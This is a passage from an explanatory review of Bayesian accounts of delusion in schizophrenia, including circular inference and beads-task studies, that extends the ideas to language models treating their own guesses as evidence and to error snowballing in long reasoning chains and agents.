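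The psychologist Samuel Gershman has argued that blaming the auxiliary can be rational, and Lincoln and colleagues list his work among the ideas that could improve models of delusion. Suppose the man is 90 percent sure that his wife is an impostor and, independently, 60 percent sure that his relatives would object to one. If she is an impostor, there is a 40 percent chance that they would hug her anyway. If she is his wife, they certainly would. The hug therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 for "impostor":

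9 × 0.4 = 3.6

Odds of 3.6 to 1 are a probability of 78 percent, so his belief in the impostor has weakened only slightly. His confidence in the assumption about his relatives has dropped from 60 to 13 percent. If he had been 95 percent sure that they would object, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.05, and his belief in the impostor would have fallen to 31 percent. A core belief is well protected when the person is much surer of it than of the assumptions that connect it to the evidence.

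The protection also lasts when the same relatives hug her again. If she is an impostor, their first hug already proved that they do not object, so a second has a likelihood ratio of 1. But suppose a doctor and then a passport official also accept the wife as genuine. If the man makes a new excuse for each, and would have given each excuse a 40 percent chance beforehand, his confidence should fall to 59 percent and then to 37 percent. Auxiliary hypotheses explain well how delusions adapt to new facts, but to explain a delusion that lasts for years among many different people, the model also needs an extremely strong starting belief or a single excuse broad enough to cover everyone.

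### The beads task and "jumping to conclusions"

The most common laboratory test of these ideas uses two jars of beads, one mostly blue and the other mostly green. The experimenter secretly picks a jar and draws beads from it one at a time until the participant is ready to guess which jar it is. People with schizophrenia tend to guess after fewer beads than healthy people. Researchers call this "jumping to conclusions", and Parrott lists it among the evidence for a disturbance of predictive processing.

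*A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia* (Baker, Konova et al., 2019) describes several problems with this evidence. People who misunderstand the instructions, feel rushed or have general cognitive difficulties also guess early. In most versions there is no penalty for a wrong guess, so guessing quickly is a sensible way to finish a dull task. Earlier studies had also not found a consistent link between early guessing and the severity of delusions.

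They designed a stricter version and analysed results from 24 patients and 21 healthy volunteers, all of whom had shown that they understood it. Eleven of the patients were not taking antipsychotic medication. Participants began each round with $30 and could buy up to eight beads at 30 cents each. A wrong guess cost $15. Before every choice, they estimated the probability of each jar. The session had a minimum length, so participants gained nothing by hurrying.

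Patients with more severe delusions asked for more beads, especially when the colours were split 60 to 40, which made the jars hardest to tell apart. The correlation between delusion severity and this tendency was 0.51, and 0.79 among the unmedicated patients. Patients with severe delusions also guessed more accurately in the hardest rounds. The patients who drew fewer beads than the healthy volunteers were those with milder delusions. Early guessing in schizophrenia may therefore be largely unrelated to delusions. In this study, differences in socio-economic status largely accounted for it.

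To look for a cause, the researchers used the stated probabilities to model each new belief as a weighted sum of the previous belief and the latest bead. Patients with more severe delusions put more weight on the previous belief (correlation 0.46), so early beads kept more of their influence. They did not start out favouring either jar.

It may seem odd that people who rely heavily on early beads would ask for more of them. The order of the beads helps to explain it. In a 60:40 round, each blue bead multiplies the odds of the blue jar by 1.5, and each green bead divides them by the same amount. Compare a person who carries the previous belief forward in full with one who keeps only half of it (measured as the logarithm of the odds) each time a bead appears:

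| Beads drawn | Keeps all of the previous belief | Keeps half |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue, blue | 77% sure of blue | 67% sure of blue |
| Green, blue, blue | 60% sure of blue | 62% sure of blue |

Holding on to what the early beads suggest makes people confident sooner if those beads point to the right jar and later if they do not. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a different order of beads could reverse their result, and they caution against using the number of draws to measure how people reason.

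The reported beliefs are therefore the more useful finding, and they support the idea that delusions involve relying too much on existing beliefs. However, the sample was small, and a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in severity. The beliefs were also only a few seconds old and concerned beads, which don't provoke fear. Other studies disagree with one another. Adams, Vincent and colleagues summarise several in which people with schizophrenia changed their minds too much after unexpected information and too little after expected information. Often neither tendency was related to the severity of their delusions.

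### Brain imaging and its critics

In a 2007 brain-imaging study described by Bortolotti and Miyazono, Corlett and his colleagues looked directly for prediction errors. Participants learned which foods went with allergic reactions and predicted what would happen next. In healthy people, an area of the right prefrontal cortex was much more active when a prediction failed than when it succeeded. The difference was smaller in patients with delusions, as if confirmed predictions also surprised them. Responses were more abnormal in patients with more severe delusions, and healthy volunteers given ketamine showed a similar pattern.

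Griffiths, Langdon, Le Pelley and Coltheart later reviewed this research. They thought that the evidence as a whole supported the prediction-error theory, but Corlett and Fletcher report three criticisms of the experiments and answer each:

- **Behaviour.** The task should have led participants to change their minds about one food after learning about another, and their answers did not clearly show this. Psychosis did not disrupt their answers either. Corlett and Fletcher say that there was a trend in the expected direction and that brain imaging is more sensitive than behaviour, though they admit that this is speculation.
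- **Inference from location.** Activity in the prefrontal cortex can have many causes, so it does not prove that a prediction error occurred. They reply that the same spot had responded to prediction errors in several of their earlier learning tasks, which makes that reading reasonable in a similar one.
- **Comparison trials.** The trials that served as a baseline differed from the others in more than surprise. They reply that their original study of healthy people controlled for this. They concede that the studies of patients and ketamine used a simpler baseline, but an additional analysis based on how wrong each prediction was gave the same result.

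The second reply is fair, but it makes the patient studies depend on the earlier ones. Corlett and Fletcher accept that no single comparison isolates prediction error.

They also describe a simpler experiment. Participants first learned that apples caused an allergy, and then that apples and bananas together caused the same allergy. The apples already explained the reaction, so participants had no reason to blame the bananas. Some did anyway, and among 17 participants this mistake had a correlation of 0.5 with the strength of magical beliefs. Unlike the 2007 study, this one found the effect in what people said as well as in their brains. But the participants were healthy, and odd beliefs are not the same as delusions.

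### Priors that are both too weak and too strong

The canonical account uses weak priors to explain how delusions form, but most explanations of why they persist rely on strong ones. The evidence is also split. Resistance to visual illusions suggests weak priors, but Sterzer and colleagues cite an experiment that trained people to expect a sound until some of them heard it when it was absent. People who hear voices were more susceptible, which suggests strong priors. Reviewers still describe schizophrenia in opposite ways, and *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (2026) characterises it as giving too much weight to priors and too little to the senses.

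The usual reply is that both are true in different places or at different times. *A continuum hypothesis of psychotomimetic rapid antidepressants* (2021) summarises one version, in which priors in early perception weaken first and more abstract beliefs grow stronger as the illness progresses. Sterzer and colleagues add that the senses may differ from one another. In a study they cite, healthy people viewed ambiguous images. Those prone to hallucinations relied more on prior knowledge of both the overall scene and its details, while those prone to delusions relied less on prior knowledge of the details.

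This reply is coherent, and the neighbour example shows why the theory needs something like it, because the weighting has to change after the belief forms. But a theory that allows any prior to be weak or strong at any level can fit any result. Harding and colleagues make this complaint about earlier versions. Direct measurements would help, but *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* (2022) notes that researchers have few ways to measure the relevant signals in the human brain.

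Lincoln and colleagues also ask why faulty weighting of evidence would affect only certain levels, and why it wouldn't distort many more of a person's beliefs. They add that some people with the Capgras delusion briefly realise that their belief is wrong. If high-level beliefs shape perception, that insight should change how the loved one seems to them and so help to end the delusion, but it does not.

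### Why an impostor?

Even a complete account of precision might not explain why people adopt the particular delusions they do. Parrott compares the problem to explaining why he went on holiday to Greece this year instead of Spain, where he usually goes. If Spain has become too expensive, that explains why he did not go there, but not why he chose Greece over Italy or over staying at home. Similarly, an overweighted prediction error could explain why a man stops believing that the woman in front of him is his wife, but not why he decides that she is an impostor. He could instead have concluded that she had changed her appearance or that he had a brain injury, or he could have reached no conclusion.

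A Bayesian model can produce the impostor belief if the modeller gives it a suitable prior, as McKay did, but that prior is then part of the explanation and must itself be explained. Nobody can consider every possible hypothesis, so the brain must also generate a short list before it weighs the evidence. Cordelia Fine and her colleagues call many delusions "nonstarters", meaning ideas so far-fetched that most people would never consider them as explanations. Parrott argues that something has probably gone wrong in how the brain generates this list.

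Corlett and colleagues answer that people draw hypotheses from their own fears and their culture. They add that other people's intentions are especially hard to predict, which may be why so many delusions concern them. Parrott objects that appealing to fears and culture only restates what needs explaining. Harding and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism, in which a person's first guesses come from a store of past conclusions, so someone with a history of trauma might reach a threatening interpretation first. That could explain why a person suspects the neighbours, but it is less helpful in explaining why a man believes his wife is an impostor, since few people have met an impostor. Parrott does not think this is a reason to abandon the framework, but regards it as a partial explanation.

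### Other explanations of why delusions last

The dispute over precision concerns only some of the available theories. Lincoln and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2026 and found 74 models that say something about why delusions persist, although only two of them focus on that question:

| Perspective | Models |
|---|---|
| Cognitive-behavioural | 25 |
| Bayesian | 18 |
| Neurobiological | 11 |
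| Motivational | 8 |
| Associative learning | 6 |
| Social | 6 |

Many of the other theories emphasise what a delusion does for the person. Any explanation can bring relief after a period of confusion, which reinforces the belief. A man who thinks his neighbours want to hurt him may also avoid them, so he never has the friendly conversations that might change his mind. If he withdraws from everyone, nobody is left to correct him. But avoidance cannot easily explain grandiose delusions, which need not involve fear, or delusions in people who keep up their social lives.

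Lincoln and colleagues combine the proposals into one framework, in which a delusion begins as an attempt to explain something ambiguous and its consequences help to maintain it. Most of the proposed causes correlate with delusions, but none of the models satisfactorily explains what happens in the mind when someone with a delusion faces contrary evidence. To show that a particular reasoning fault keeps delusions going, researchers would have to reduce the fault and find that the delusions weaken substantially. Lincoln and colleagues know of no study that has done this for any proposed fault.

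## How can a reasoner mistake its own conclusions for new evidence?

The dispute over precision is about how much weight a person gives to evidence. But a person can also give evidence a reasonable weight and then count it again when it comes back in another form. For example, a listener can mistake a copy of someone's testimony for a second witness's account. A single mind or machine can make the same mistake with its own conclusion, treating it as new information when it encounters it again.

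A little evidence then goes a long way, because likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then finds evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is true. The odds should rise from 1 to 2, which is a probability of about 0.67. If the person counts the same evidence five times, the odds become

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

and the probability is 32/33, or about 0.97. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, since each multiplication is what Bayes' rule prescribes for a new, independent piece of evidence.

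### Passing messages around a network

Computer scientists ran into this problem when they wrote programs to spread evidence through a network of connected beliefs. In belief propagation, which Judea Pearl described in 1988, each point in the network represents one unknown and sends its neighbours messages about what its evidence implies for them. Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024), in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, explain that a point's message to a neighbour includes all of its information except what came from that neighbour, which prevents double counting.

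Suppose Ann and Ben want to know whether a bridge is closed, and both start at even odds. Ann has seen a road sign with a likelihood ratio of 2, and Ben has heard an independent traffic report with a likelihood ratio of 3. Together the evidence justifies odds of 6 to 1 that the bridge is closed, or 86 percent. Ann tells Ben about the sign, and his odds rise to 6. If Ben then passes on only his own factor of 3, Ann also reaches 6. But if he reports his full odds of 6 and she treats them as new evidence, she multiplies them by her own 2 and gets 12. If he repeats his report and she makes the same mistake, her odds rise to 72, and a third report takes them to 432, although neither of them has gathered any new evidence about the bridge.

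The rule is enough for two people, but it fails in longer loops. If Ben also talks to Carla, and Carla talks to Ann, then Ann's road sign can come back to her through Carla. All three have followed the rule, because Carla never heard about the sign from Ann. Bouttier and colleagues note that belief propagation gives exact answers in networks without loops, but in networks with loops its answers can be wrong or never settle. A message is only a number and carries no record of where it came from, so their improved version has to learn how strongly to correct for returning messages. It did much better than the original in tests on networks with loops.

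### Circular inference in the brain

In *Circular inferences in schizophrenia* (2013), Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève argued that if the brain failed to remove returning messages, it would mistake prior beliefs for observations and vice versa, and count both several times. They called this circular inference.

Most long-range connections in the brain are excitatory, meaning they make the receiving cells more active. A signal that travels up the hierarchy can therefore come back down and set off another round of signals. Jardri and Denève think that inhibition normally cancels the part of a signal that the receiver could already have predicted, but that some of it gets through when excitation outweighs inhibition.

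The echo can start with an expectation or with an observation. In a descending loop, the woman's expectation that her neighbour is hostile travels down to the level that processes the neighbour's remark, and returns as if the remark itself had sounded hostile. In an ascending loop, a slightly curt remark suggests hostility, and that suggestion comes back down as if she had known all along that the neighbour was hostile.

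### The fishing experiment

Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, looked for these loops in 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy people of similar age, gender and education. In each of 240 rounds, participants first saw two baskets, whose sizes showed how much a fisherman preferred each of two lakes. This was the prior. The lakes then replaced the baskets, each with 50 fish in a different mix of red and black. The fisherman was holding a red fish, which served as the evidence, and participants marked on a scale how sure they were about which lake it came from. If two thirds of the fish in the right-hand lake were red and one third of those in the left-hand lake were, the red fish would have a likelihood ratio of 2 for the right-hand lake.

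The researchers compared three models of the answers. Simple Bayes combines the two sources at face value. Weighted Bayes allows a person to discount either source. The circular model also allows each source to echo. For a person who trusts both sources completely, it reduces to

log posterior odds = (1 + 2p) × log prior odds + (1 + 2s) × log likelihood ratio

where p is the strength of the descending loops and s the strength of the ascending ones. The 2 is there because the echo contaminates both the upward and the downward signal. If s is 2, the evidence counts five times, as in the example that reached 0.97.

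In the weighted model, distrust can only weaken evidence, so no piece of evidence counts more than once. The participants' answers broke this limit when the odds were close to even, where small changes in the proportion of red fish moved their confidence too far, especially among the patients. The table gives each model's score on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra settings, and lower scores are better.

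| Model | Adjustable settings per person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 0 | 8,464 |
| Weighted Bayes | 2 | 5,293 |
| Circular inference | 4 | 1,220 |

The circular model also fitted the healthy participants best, so a mild form of overcounting may be normal. *Circular inference in bistable perception* suggests something similar about healthy people's vision, and proposes that loops help explain why some ambiguous pictures seem to flip between two interpretations.

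The main difference between patients and healthy participants was that patients had much stronger ascending loops. These loops were stronger in patients with worse delusions (correlation 0.61) and hallucinations (0.47). Descending loops were about equally strong in both groups, but among patients they were associated with negative symptoms, such as emotional withdrawal. When the two lakes gave no evidence either way, patients with extreme ascending loops tended to choose one end of the scale at random instead of the middle. The model can reproduce this because strong enough loops amplify a tiny random disturbance into near certainty.

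These correlations come from 25 patients and many symptom scores, so the individual figures are imprecise. The experiment also did not measure excitation or inhibition in the brain. A later brain-imaging study of people with psychosis-like traits, *Functional connectivity and glutamate levels of the medial prefrontal cortex in schizotypy* (2023), found that overcounting was related to levels of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical.

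### Later tests of circular inference

Simonsen and colleagues replicated the main finding with a different task in *Taking others into account* (2021). In the study, 35 patients and 40 healthy people guessed the colour of the next marble from a jar after seeing their own sample and the guesses and stated confidence of four other people, who had each seen a separate sample. The circular model again fitted best. Patients overcounted what they had seen themselves and gave too little weight to the others. However, overcounting of direct experience was associated with both psychotic and negative symptoms, so the clear division found in 2017 did not recur.

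Angeletos Chrysaitis, Jardri and colleagues (2021), in *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits*, ran the fishing task online with 176 people, 21 of whom reported an autism diagnosis. Circular models again outperformed the others across the whole sample. But overcounting was unrelated to autism, which surprised the researchers because autism also seems to involve an imbalance between excitation and inhibition. It was also unrelated to delusion-like beliefs, although only eight participants scored above the usual patient average for such beliefs.

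The same study shows that the strength of the loops is hard to measure. The researchers simulated participants with known settings and checked whether their method could recover those settings. The correlations between the true and recovered values were above 0.9 for the weights, but only 0.54 to 0.71 for the strength of the loops. The researchers also point out that someone who looks only at which basket is bigger, and ignores by how much, would seem to be overcounting the prior.

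These results are hard to reconcile with those of Baker and colleagues, who found that patients with worse delusions relied more on beliefs they had formed early in the beads task. An ascending loop might produce this pattern, since it makes early evidence look like background knowledge, but neither experiment tested that. Overcounting in these tasks is fairly well supported, but its link to delusions is less certain because it rests on two studies with 60 patients in total.

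### Learning from one's own actions

Circular inference amplifies an existing signal, even if that signal is only noise. A program that imitates people can go further and treat its own random choice as evidence. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this an auto-suggestive delusion. They study it in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series and include language models.

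This mistake comes from confusing seeing an action with causing it. If a neighbour who always checks the forecast leaves home with an umbrella, that is evidence of rain. But someone who hands her an umbrella at the door learns nothing about the weather from seeing her carry it, because her carrying it no longer depends on the forecast.

Causality researchers use different notation for the two cases. P(θ | a) is the probability of a hidden fact θ after observing action a, and computing it is called conditioning. P(θ | do(a)) is the probability of θ when something other than θ has determined the action. Determining the action this way is called intervening.

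Take a padlock with four equally likely codes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A model learns from recordings of experts who always know the code and enter it correctly, but the recordings never show how they know it. The model then has to open a new padlock. It has no idea which code is right, so it picks one at random and enters 01. If it conditions on this action as it would on an expert's, it gets

P(θ = 01 | a = 01) = (1 × 1/4) / (1 × 1/4 + 0 × 3/4) = 1

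The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that an expert would enter 01 if the code were 01 and if it were something else. The model is now certain of the code, and it would have been just as certain of any other code it had happened to pick. But its own choice had a probability of 1/4 whatever the code was, so the correct calculation is

P(θ = 01 | do(a = 01)) = (1/4 × 1/4) / (1/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4) = 1/4

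The model can still learn from what happens next. If the lock stays shut, it should rule out 01 and give each of the other codes a probability of 1/3. A model that was certain of 01 had given this outcome a probability of zero, so it can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

### How failure can increase confidence

The error is harder to notice when the experts are imperfect, as they usually are. Ortega and colleagues simulated a player with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The experts choose the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, so an expert is six times as likely to choose a given machine if it is the best one. A payout from the chosen machine is three times as likely if that machine is the best, and a loss is one third as likely.

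| Result | Correct likelihood ratio | If the model also counts its own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Machine pays | 3 | 6 × 3 = 18 |
| Machine does not pay | 1/3 | 6 × 1/3 = 2 |

A model that counts its own choices as evidence assigns a machine a higher probability of being the best each time it plays that machine, even when it loses. Before the first round, each machine has a 20 percent chance of being the best. After five straight losses on one machine, the model puts that machine's chance at 89 percent, when the correct figure is about 0.1 percent.

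Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs of each method. In one run, a model that conditioned on its own actions chose the same bad machine 19 times and won only five times. Another run with this method also settled on a bad machine, and the third found the best one. In all three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine. Six runs are only an illustration, but the likelihood ratios are the reason a model that conditions on its own actions gets stuck.

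The brain seems to guard against a similar mistake by sending a copy of each movement command to its sensory areas, so that it can tell the body's own movements from outside events. Ortega and colleagues compare interventions to this copy. This mechanism may explain why people can't tickle themselves, as well as the results of the finger-pressing task.

### Training on the model's own output

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with a real but very small model. Their padlock had 15 switches. Ten had the same correct positions in every game, and the other five had correct positions that changed from game to game. A player flipped one switch at a time until the lock opened. The model learned from games played by experts who knew the whole code, so it could learn the ten fixed positions but had no way to know the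 other five.

As expected, the model acted as if it knew them. In a simpler version with three unknown switches, it was almost certain that the lock would open after it had tried only four of the eight combinations. Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the model's predictions and the correct probabilities, where zero means no gap. The model scored 1.386, the same score that certainty about the code would get in the four-code example.

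They then trained the model further on games it had played itself, marked as failures when the lock stayed shut. The score fell to 0.177. In these games the player no longer knew the code, so the model could learn how often its own moves worked. The share of locks it opened hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, so the extra training mostly taught the model that it might not have succeeded.

This remedy works only because the lock supplied the results. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained on its own text, without such feedback, would merely confirm its existing biases. More recordings of experts would not help either. According to Douglas and colleagues, even a perfect predictor of the experts would make this mistake, because the recordings leave out what the experts saw.

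### From padlocks to language

Douglas and colleagues suggest how the same thing could happen in a language model. Someone asks a model who wrote a research paper. The model lacks the answer and guesses "Maxwell". Its context now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. In the model's training text, people who wrote such statements had usually seen the paper. If the model reads its own statement the same way, it treats its guess as a report from someone who had looked it up, and it may go on to defend the claim or build on it.

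The model's sentence, like a message in belief propagation, carries no record of where it came from, so the model can mistake its own conclusion for new evidence. But developers usually train AI assistants further on the assistants' own answers, graded by people or programs, and Douglas and colleagues think this reduces the problem. They left tests on full-scale language models for later work.

An auto-suggestive delusion also requires a cause hidden from the model. If the code is engraved on the padlock, the model has the same information as the experts, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small wherever the context largely determines the answer. A model with the paper's title page in its context has little need to guess the author. The risk is greatest when people would have relied on something missing from the context, such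 as a document the model has not opened or the result of a test it has not run.

A model can also be right to become more confident as it reasons. Suppose a note on the four-code padlock says that the two digits add up to 1 and that the second is larger than the first. Before working through the note, a model might give 01 a probability of 1/4. The first clue leaves only 01 and 10, and the second leaves only 01. The model is right to move from 1/4 to certainty without new outside information, because if the code had been different, the note would have been different and the same reasoning would have led to a different answer. A random guess of 01 doesn't justify more confidence, because the model could have made it whatever the code was.

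### Evidence from current models

Several papers from 2026 are relevant to this mechanism in modern language models, but none isolates it. The closest in form is *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which treats an image-describing model's internal belief about which objects are in the picture as a common cause of the words it has already written and the word it writes next. A model that wrongly believes the picture shows a dinner table might mention a fork and then a knife. The mention of a fork would seem to be evidence for a knife, although both came from the same mistaken belief. The hidden cause here is the model's own belief, whereas in the padlock example it was something only the experts knew.

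*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) replaced stretches of human writing with either random words or fluent text from a language model. The fluent text harmed prediction of the first human word that followed more than the random words did. One explanation is that a model can ignore obvious noise but uses fluent text to predict what comes next. The paper also points out that human writing has to fit a continuation that does not adapt to it. Generated text doesn't have to, because the model writes the continuation to fit. The experiment concerns next-word prediction, so it does not show that models become too confident in their own conclusions.

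*TRACE* (2026) applies a related argument to models that check themselves. A model's reasoning, its review of that reasoning and its repeated answers to the same question all come from closely related probability distributions, so agreement among them "may be a property of the basin, not of the world", where the basin is the set of answers the model tends to settle on. The paper argues for this claim without testing it experimentally, but the logic is the same as for copied testimony.

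In Smolin and Wilder's experiment on uncertain questions, a model's answers depended heavily on which passage of reasoning it had written. Models that treat their own text as evidence would behave this way, but so would models that were summarising what they had just written. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could have a model state something it can only guess at, and later ask how probable the statement is. They could then show it the same sentence as a report from someone who had checked. A model that keeps track of where its claims come from should become more confident only in the second case. Strong models would probably pass if the text labelled the first statement as a guess. A guess that the model has written down as fact, like "Maxwell", would be a harder and more realistic test.

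## How does one early error spread through a long chain of reasoning?

When a model writes down a guess as fact, like "Maxwell", the guess stays in the context, and every later step can build on it. The damage depends on how often new errors appear and how often the model repairs them.

### Errors with and without repair

Suppose each step of a chain is right with probability 0.99, regardless of the other steps, and the model never repairs an error. The probability that 100 steps are all right is then

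0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who claimed in 2023 that models that write one token at a time are doomed to fail at long outputs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same arithmetic also gives reason for hope, because a small gain in accuracy per step lets a model complete many more steps. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and raising the probability to 0.999 increases that to about 693 steps.

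Repair changes the result. Suppose that reasoning on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that reasoning that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. In the long run, the share of steps in error is

e / (e + r)

If e is 0.01, the repair rate makes an enormous difference:

| Repair rate per step | Average length of an error | Chance of being in error at step 100 | Share of steps in error in the long run |
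|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never ends | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 43% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 5% | 5% |

Several of these assumptions don't hold for real models. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that most of the risk comes from a few key tokens, so errors don't accumulate evenly. Errors also affect one another. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks fell more sharply than it would if errors were independent.

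The risk may also change during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls during a task. But this is the risk for runs that have not yet failed, and it could still be much higher in runs that have already gone wrong.

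Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that agents in 2,518 runs were much more likely to make an error right after another error. In software engineering, agents got the next step wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. This does not prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult part of a task could produce several in a row.

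### Hallucination snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) looked for cases where an early error caused later ones. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, asking whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a certain state had attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost always began with "yes" or "no", before doing any of the work the question required. When that first word was wrong, they then produced false claims to support it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because it equaled 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685.

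The researchers then asked about these false claims in separate conversations. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. The models could therefore often identify a claim as false, but still made it after committing to an answer. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing. Asking the models to think step by step made wrong answers much rarer, but about 95 percent of the remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that the model could reject in a separate conversation.

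Reasoning models now work through a problem before answering, so they rarely commit to an answer in their first word and then have to justify it. Errors can still snowball within a long text. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long factual answers from small open models. In one model family, a claim that followed an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model about 13 times larger.

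The ratio is higher for the larger model mainly because that model makes far fewer errors to begin with, although Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models. After a supported claim, the larger model's next claim was unsupported 29 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the smallest model. The ratios imply that after an unsupported claim, the figures were roughly 50 and 80 percent, so the larger model was more reliable in both cases.

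Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to adjust the word probabilities in the text between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second errors, which suggests more strongly than the ratios do that the first error helps cause the second.

### The self-conditioning effect

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model's context contains a dictionary that maps many five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total should be 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair".

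The first experiments used open models that had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

The researchers also scored each turn separately, checking whether the model had added the right number to its previous total. A turn could count as correct even if that total was already wrong, so one earlier mistake did not lower every later score. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

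A model's accuracy could fall over a long task because its context grows longer or because the context contains errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length mattered. Accuracy fell further as they added errors. They call this the self-conditioning effect, in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own errors or errors presented as its own.

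Sinha and colleagues suggest that mistakes lead to more mistakes because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. This can happen even when an early error doesn't make later steps harder, as when a wrong total has no effect on how hard the next word is to look up. It also differs from treating a conclusion as new evidence, because the model need not become surer of anything.

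Even models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, became less accurate as the researchers added errors to their history. When that history was correct, these models were almost perfect at turn 100.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have started fresh on each turn, because the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns and their new reasoning did not refer to their old answers. Prompting other models to write out a chain of thought did not remove the effect.

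### Checking the record or shortening it

Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, and the shorter the window, the longer the model stayed accurate. But this method suits a running total unusually well, because the model needs only the last total and the new word. The method also cannot correct a total that is already wrong, since the words needed to recalculate it may no longer be in the context.

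*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) studied how such a wrong value survives. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed up to 400 records without thinking first and numbered each one. Under normal conditions, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. Each new line followed correctly from the one before, as in Hunter's log. When a reminder of the correct number came before every later record, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

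In another experiment, Serval added irrelevant text before each record, which led to counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. No errors occurred when an exact reminder came with every record. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the right count and four returned to it but later lost it. The task was simple and required the model to keep a count, so continuing from the last number was reasonable. The reminders also came from an experimenter who knew the answer, and a working agent may not have that help.

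Removing an error from an agent's history can do harm if the error has already changed something outside that history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks such as filling in a weekly plan. The researchers paused agents that had entered a wrong value and had another model continue from the same point. With the original history, the second model got 50 percent of a set of remaining entries right. When the researchers corrected the value in the history but left it wrong in the plan, the figure fell to 44 percent. When they left the error visible and added a note explaining it, the figure rose to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for a note of the same length with no useful content.

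One possible explanation is that the model used the history to work out what remained to be done, and the entry appeared finished in the rewritten version. A clean history helped in the running-total task because the mistakes there existed only in the text.

### Evidence that reasoning models recover

The strongest evidence against runaway errors comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They took correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models and disrupted them at five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through. They inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph or the start of reasoning about another topic. Each model then continued from its altered chain eight times. In most cases, the models still answered nearly all the problems correctly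 in at least five of the eight attempts. The two strongest models stayed above 99 percent accuracy even after five wrong steps interspersed with their own reasoning.

Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". Doubt appeared in about 15 percent of sentences in undisturbed reasoning, rose sharply after most of the disruptions and returned to normal within about five sentences. But paraphrasing the reasoning so far, without changing its content, cut the share of doubtful sentences to about 8 percent and reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false facts.

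Recovery also makes the chain of reasoning longer. A false fact lengthened it by 11 to 66 percent in eight of the models and made it almost five times as long in the ninth. The Wikipedia text lengthened it by at least 53 percent in every model.

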